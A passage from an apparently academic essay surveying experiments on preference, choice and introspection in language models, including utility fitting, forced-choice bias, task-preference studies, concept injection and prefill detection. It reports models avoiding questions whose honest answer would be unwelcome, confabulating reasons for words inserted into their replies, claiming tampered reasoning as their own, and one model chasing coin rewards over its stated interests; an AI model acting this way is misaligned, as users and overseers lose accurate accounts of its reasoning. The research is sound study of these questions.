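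Taylor's last requirement is *strong evaluation*, in which people judge their motives by the kind of person those motives would make them, as when someone refuses to run away because she wants to be brave. As Dai points out, a system whose motives are fixed while it runs does nothing like this. But Taylor thinks that animals have original purposes although they are not strong evaluators, so by his own account a creature can have purposes of its own without strong evaluation. Strong evaluation belongs to reflective agency, and to the question of who can be morally responsible, which is Dai's main concern. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) similarly treats intentional and reflective agency as different levels, connecting the first with planning, memory and learning, and the second with introspection and awareness of one's situation.

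A program could adjust how it chooses. At a temperature of 0.1 instead of 0.2, the softmax program would do A about 88 per cent of the time and earn an average of 0.98 per turn instead of 0.95. A second routine could compare the two temperatures and select the lower one. It would then be ranking ways of acting on a ranking, which might even count as a second-order preference in the economists' sense. Taylor would reply that the routine only compares how much each temperature earns and does not evaluate whether reward is worth pursuing.

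## What has been measured of preference and self-knowledge in language models

A large language model is a network that takes a text and scores every *token* (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the next token is usually drawn at random according to them. Developers first train the network to predict human writing and then to answer as a helpful assistant. Because the scores are for tokens, not for actions such as doing one task rather than another, researchers can't read a model's preferences from them as they can with the two-action program. Instead, they offer the model choices and look for a pattern in its answers.

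### Fitting utilities to answers

In the best-known experiment, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which state the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the results.

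They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the answers. Each outcome *x* gets an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), and the probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, a kayak has 0, and both variances are 1, the model should choose the parrot about 76 per cent of the time.

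A model's answers might not fit any such utilities. For example, they could form a cycle, in which the model chooses *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*. A model that answered at random would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. The largest models produced them in less than 1 per cent of triples, and larger models were also more decisive.

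If these results are sound, something in the largest models ranks the outcomes consistently. But most of these outcomes aren't the model's own actions. A model that ranks getting a parrot above getting a kayak is like the farmer who prefers that it rain, so the experiment doesn't test for the kind of ranking that could be an intention.

Imitation is also hard to rule out. Mazeika and colleagues cite the coherence of the answers as evidence that models do not merely parrot their training data. But people rank such outcomes fairly consistently in their writing. For example, hardly anyone writes as if owning a kayak mattered more than reducing global poverty. A network that predicted what a sensible person would answer would therefore rarely contradict itself either.

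### How forced choice can manufacture a preference

A model that may only answer "A" or "B" has to name one of them whether or not it ranks the options. Let *d* be how strongly it leans towards *x* over *y*, and *b* how strongly it leans towards whichever option comes first, both measured in log-odds. The probability that it chooses *x* is

- 1/(1 + *e*^−(*d* + *b*)) when *x* comes first;
- 1/(1 + *e*^−(*d* − *b*)) when *x* comes second.

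Suppose the model has no preference between *x* and *y*, so *d* = 0, but *b* = 1. It chooses *x* 73 per cent of the time when *x* comes first and 27 per cent when it comes second. A researcher who always listed *x* first would wrongly conclude that the model prefers *x*. Averaging over both orders gives 50 per cent, which correctly shows no preference.

Averaging works less well when researchers set the temperature to zero, so that the model always gives its most probable answer. If *d* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, the model always chooses *x* when *x* comes first and never when *x* comes second, so the average is 50 per cent even though the model leans towards *x*. If *b* = 0 and *d* = 0.01, the model chooses *x* every time, so a negligible lean looks like a firm preference.

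*GYROval* (2026) cites work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues in which models' answers to survey questions became close to random after adjustment for the order and labels of the options. It also cites Moore and colleagues, who found models fairly consistent between multiple-choice and open-ended questions, so the matter isn't settled. In *GYROval*'s own test items, the second option is on average longer and more hedged, so a model could be responding to length or hedging as well as to the value the option expresses.

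The language of the question also affects which option a model chooses. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) compares eight models' answers to 18 dilemmas in two languages. Translating the dilemmas into English changed the models' rates of choosing an option by about 0.20 on average and reversed between two and six choices per model. Claude Opus had less extreme choice rates than Claude Haiku in both languages, so comparisons between models may be more stable than the preferences that researchers ascribe to each.

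One remedy is to let models decline to choose, so that a model with no ranking can indicate this. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds "Equal Preference" and "Depends / Cannot Decide" to the two usual answers, and tests every ordered pair of 16 values in five wordings.

Some of these findings count more than others against the preference analysis. Condition 3 requires a preference at the time of acting, and people's preferences also shift with the description of their options. A model that changes its answer when a dilemma is in English might have a preference that depends on the description, but a model that answers "A" whatever "A" stands for isn't ranking the options.

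### Choosing a task and then doing it

Other experiments concern the model's own actions. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models from ten providers a choice between two tasks and required them to start on the one they chose. The researchers randomised the order of the tasks and separately estimated each model's bias towards a position so they could remove it from the results.

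In the first of the three experiments, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting Fahrenheit to Celsius or sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. When tedious and creative tasks required the same length of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones. This gap was larger in more capable models, though the correlation with capability was only 0.49 (p = 0.05) when the Gemini models were excluded.

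In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. People had written 180 of the questions for the website Quora. Wang and colleagues produced the other 20, which they call "leisure" questions, by letting models write freely and then using a language model to construct questions that would elicit similar texts. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to every other type. The gap between the most and least popular types was usually large enough for a model to choose the more popular one 97 per cent of the time.

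Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Based on the measured effect, they would choose such a question only about one time in seven, other things being equal. In the third experiment, which used work tasks from 44 occupations, the models agreed less with one another.

This experiment is better evidence for the preference analysis than a ranking of parrots and kayaks. The prompt describes two things the model could do, and the model names one and then does it. If the result is sound, many models rank some of their own possible actions above others, regardless of the order in which the prompt lists them. The experiment doesn't test the power condition. One could test that by telling a model that it had lost the tool needed for its favourite task and seeing whether it stopped choosing that task.

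Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are *emergent*, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. For example, developers often reward models for doing tedious work, yet the models avoid it. But imitation could explain this, since people often complain about tedious work. The leisure result has an even simpler explanation. A leisure question is one whose answer resembles what the model writes when left alone, so choosing it may only mean choosing the most probable kind of text. The quality of the writing may also have affected the choice, since language models wrote these questions and models in the same study preferred well-written ones.

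Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, includes tests of task preference in its *system cards*, the reports it publishes with new models. According to Wang and colleagues, the cards for Claude 4 (2025), Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos (both 2026) cover five features of a task: how harmless, helpful, difficult and urgent it is, and how much agency it involves. The tests cover only Claude models, so they can't show whether a preference comes from how Anthropic trains its assistant or is common to language models.

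### Declining and leaving

All the choices so far are between two tasks, and a model might rank them the same way whether it would gladly do both or would rather do neither.

*Social Priors* (2026) adds the option of doing no task and sets its utility at zero, so a task with positive utility is one the model tends to choose over opting out. There are 30 creative and 30 tedious tasks, and the prompts vary who benefits. A user may need the result, a third party may use it, or nobody may read it. If a model's ranking of the tasks changes with the beneficiary, the ranking can't depend only on the kind of work.

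A refusal alone doesn't show that a model would rather leave the conversation. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) describes models that refuse a request but stay when they could leave, for example when a user wants help hiding that they planted a bomb in a crowded building. It suggests that the model stays because it can protect people by dissuading the user. A simpler explanation is that training has taught the model to refuse such requests and keep talking.

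Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 a tool for ending abusive conversations, which it presented as part of its research on model welfare. With the tool, the model has an alternative to continuing and is told that it is available, as the first two conditions of the preference analysis require.

### Four rooms of letters

A person who says she prefers philosophy to coding should, other things being equal, choose a philosophy book over a coding one. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, tested whether three Claude models behave as they say they would like to. They first asked each model 300 times, in three wordings, to talk about anything it liked or to name what it would most like to talk about. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 kept returning to consciousness and understanding, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 mentioned AI and creativity more often.

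The models then explored a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room had letters about the model's stated interests. The others had coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. After touring all the rooms, the model could enter a room, read and answer letters, or wait.

In some sessions the model was free to explore. In others, after four letters, it learned that entering a room now cost coins. It had 200 coins, and the room with its stated interests cost 20, the room with criticism 2, and the others 10. In a third set of sessions, entering a room earned coins, 2 for the interests and 20 for the criticism. Each model had ten sessions in each condition. The table gives the average number of letters each model read about its stated interests and, after the slash, the average number containing criticism.

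| Model | Free exploration | Entry costs coins | Entry earns coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 / 2.0 | 6.0 / 4.0 | 3.6 / 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 / 2.3 | 3.8 / 3.6 | 2.5 / 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 2.6 / 2.4 | 3.3 / 2.8 | 2.3 / 5.8 |

Opus 4 read most about its stated interests in every condition. Sonnet 4 strongly favoured its stated interests until coins were introduced as rewards. Sonnet 3.7 showed no clear favourite when free to explore, then pursued the coins once they were introduced, earning an average of 1,150 per session. Stated preferences therefore matched behaviour in two of the three models without rewards, but in only one with them.

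Sonnet 4 could have had preferences and still gone for the coins, since it could rank a disagreeable room with coins above an agreeable one without them, all things considered. But Tagliabue and Dung never told the models what the coins were for, and a model that has read a great deal about games may collect coins because players do. The coins are also a poor measure of how much Opus 4 wanted anything, because it often misjudged what it had left and sometimes behaved as if it had run out.

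If the match between what Opus 4 says it likes and what it does is sound, both seem to have a common cause, which could be the consciousness-interested character that Anthropic trained it to have. This doesn't necessarily mean that Opus 4 lacks preferences, since people also get many of theirs from their upbringing. It would be an alternative to explaining the match by preferences if the character were only a habit of producing text about consciousness and played no part in choosing rooms. Tagliabue and Dung explicitly assume that preferences drive the behaviour, and say that on more demanding views of preference their results aren't strong evidence that models have any.

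In some sessions relevant to condition 4, Sonnet 4 announced that it would visit a different room and then went on reading in the same one. If the announcement expressed a preference, that preference did not guide what the model did next. Tagliabue and Dung can't tell whether their experimental design or the model itself caused this.

Their other experiment gives reason for caution about what models say about themselves. They gave the three Claude models and Hermes, a model based on Llama 3.1, a 42-item questionnaire about well-being. They then repeated it with irrelevant changes, such as asking for a flower symbol after every word or telling the model that it disliked cats. These changes generally affected the answers, though not at random.

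### Is there a choice before the answer?

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports a test in which models were told to choose secretly among ten numbered options and then reveal their choice. It found that the models had made no choice before they were asked to reveal it, whereas a person normally would have. The text up to that point was the same in every run, so the model was in the same state each time, but its answers were spread over the ten options. When the text did contain a secret choice, the model gave that option about 99.9 per cent of the probability.

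The first answer is therefore like the two-action program doing B. The model's state leaves several options open, and a random draw settles which one it names. Once the answer is in the text, it affects what the model says later. In about 99 per cent of cases the model later preferred the option it had named, and it gave reasons for that option. The choice had led to the preference, though someone who saw only the explanation might think the reverse.

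*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that models were reluctant to change an earlier answer when they could see it and took it to be their own. When the answer supposedly came from another model, seeing it made no statistically significant difference. Models changed their minds 33.2 per cent of the time when they saw it and 31.3 per cent when they didn't.

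A model's choice of topic isn't always left to random sampling. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B eight open-ended requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and collected 50 replies to each. The assistant version of the model repeated topics much more often than the version trained only to predict text. G. and Lindsey conclude that the assistant version largely settles on a topic before producing the first token.

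This is compatible with the result about secret choices, because a state that is the same in every run can strongly favour one option even though it can't contain a different choice each time. The model's state largely determines which food it writes about, whereas the draw largely determines which of the ten numbers it gives. Only the food case is much like acting on a preference, and even there the model may strongly tend to write about one food without comparing it with others.

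### A word the model did not mean

Anyone with the right kind of access to a model can write part of its reply, called a *prefill*, and the model then continues as if it had written that part itself. Lindsey (2026) used prefills in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* to study whether Claude models can tell what they had been about to say.

One researcher showed a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. Instead of letting the model answer, he inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its reply. He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The model typically called it an accident.

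Next he changed the model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it reads. He recorded the activations when the model was about to talk about bread, subtracted the average for other words, and added the result to the model's activations on the original sentence, before the word "bread". Although the text was unchanged, the model now often said that it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind.

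Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words, and added several controls. Inserting the concept of a different word did not have the same effect, so the effect wasn't just due to interference with the activations. Nor did inserting the right concept after the prefilled word. He also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, so the concept hadn't replaced what it was reading. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1, and only when he inserted the concept a little over halfway through the network's layers.

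If this is sound, the model's answer about whether it meant a word depends partly on its own earlier internal state, not only on rereading the conversation. That is something like remembering an intention. But the preference analysis requires an intention to involve a preference, and nobody has shown that the inserted state involves a preference for saying "bread" over saying something else. The state may only make bread more prominent.

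The invented reasons resemble those of the people who explained why they had chosen a photograph they had rejected. The model's verdict depends on what Lindsey inserted, but its explanation does not describe where the word came from.

In another experiment, Lindsey asked models to write a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. The concept showed up more strongly in their activations when he told them to think about it than when he told them not to. Promising a reward for thinking about it had a similar effect. This is perhaps the closest parallel in a language model to a Weather Watcher that directs its attention, though the instruction may produce the effect without any preference of the model's own.

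### Noticing that something is odd

Lindsey also told models that he might insert a "thought" into their activations, and asked whether they noticed one. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 noticed the thought and named it correctly in about 20 per cent of trials. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an inserted thought.

Critics have concentrated on this test. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated it with 821 concepts in two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B detected an insertion in 53.9 per cent of coherent replies and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7 per cent, with no false alarms. But neither model named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer. Of the wrong concepts Qwen named, 74.8 per cent were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual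 without reliable access to what it is.

The inserted concepts could also make Qwen say other strange things. At one of the better settings, it said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as if it had hands. It noticed an inserted thought more often than that, so a general readiness to say yes doesn't fully explain the result. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) supports this by tracing how an insertion weakens the features that otherwise lead the model to answer "No". It adds that the setting is highly artificial.

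Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models can distinguish an inserted thought from an odd prompt. They told some models in ordinary text that the models were obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported this as an inserted thought. Even when the models could answer instead that someone had manipulated the prompt, they failed to tell the two apart.

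This criticism doesn't fully apply to the disowned word, because a general sense that something was odd can't explain why only the *matching* concept led the model to accept the word. Another objection from Singh and colleagues does apply. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number is too high would be right every time without representing anything about its own states. Similarly, a model could compare the word "bread" with whatever was active earlier and report whether they match. Lindsey himself says he hasn't directly shown that models represent their own states.

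G. and Lindsey found evidence of such a comparison in Llama-3.1-70B. They asked the model to reply to a request and then judge whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its reply. After the reply, they replaced what the model had stored while reading the request with what it would have stored for a request about a particular topic, such as haggis. When the replacement didn't fit a reply the model had freely produced, the model could wrongly report a prefill. They induced this error for all eight kinds of topic. When the replacement fitted a real prefill, the model stopped reporting the prefill. In the five cases they tested, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the replacement. It fell to below 0.01 in four cases and to 0.16 in the other.

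### Returning to a preference without noticing the change

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, combined prefills with preferences. They wrote 1,527 questions about harmless matters, such as whether a model would choose indie or blockbuster games, and asked each in seven wordings. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way every time. Of the 22 models, 14 had fewer than 327 such stable preferences. This suggests that the models' answers depend a good deal on wording, though a model choosing at random between two options would have had only about 24 stable preferences.

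They then inserted text that favoured the option the model normally rejected. When they inserted it in the model's reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the planted position 48.6 per cent of the time. In every model they tested, this was much more likely when the planted text opposed the model's usual choice than when it supported it. So the preference can both produce a first answer and correct a reply after someone has interfered with it, as the climber's hand lets out more rope after a jam.

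When someone had tampered with its reasoning, Opus 4.5 resisted the altered text but still claimed it as its own in 25 per cent of cases. When someone had instead written the start of its answer, it said the text wasn't its own but went along with it anyway in 28 per cent of cases. Across the different kinds of tampering, it detected opposing text between 9 and 35 per cent of the time, and it never wrongly disowned untouched text. Stronger prompting raised detection of tampered reasoning to as much as 95 per cent.

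Differences in style mainly affected whether the model said that the text was foreign, and differences in preference mainly affected whether it went back to its usual answer. In this model, returning to a preference and recognising an alien one seem to depend on different things. The preference analysis needs the ability to return to a preference for intentional action. Reflective agency would need something closer to the ability to recognise an alien preference, and also an assessment of whether to act on the preference. A few of Tagliabue and Dung's sessions seem to include such an assessment. In one, Opus 4 called its own coin-collecting "hypocritical" and stopped itself from entering more rooms. But people write about temptation in the same terms, and without evidence about what produced the model's words, imitation explains them as well as a real assessment does.
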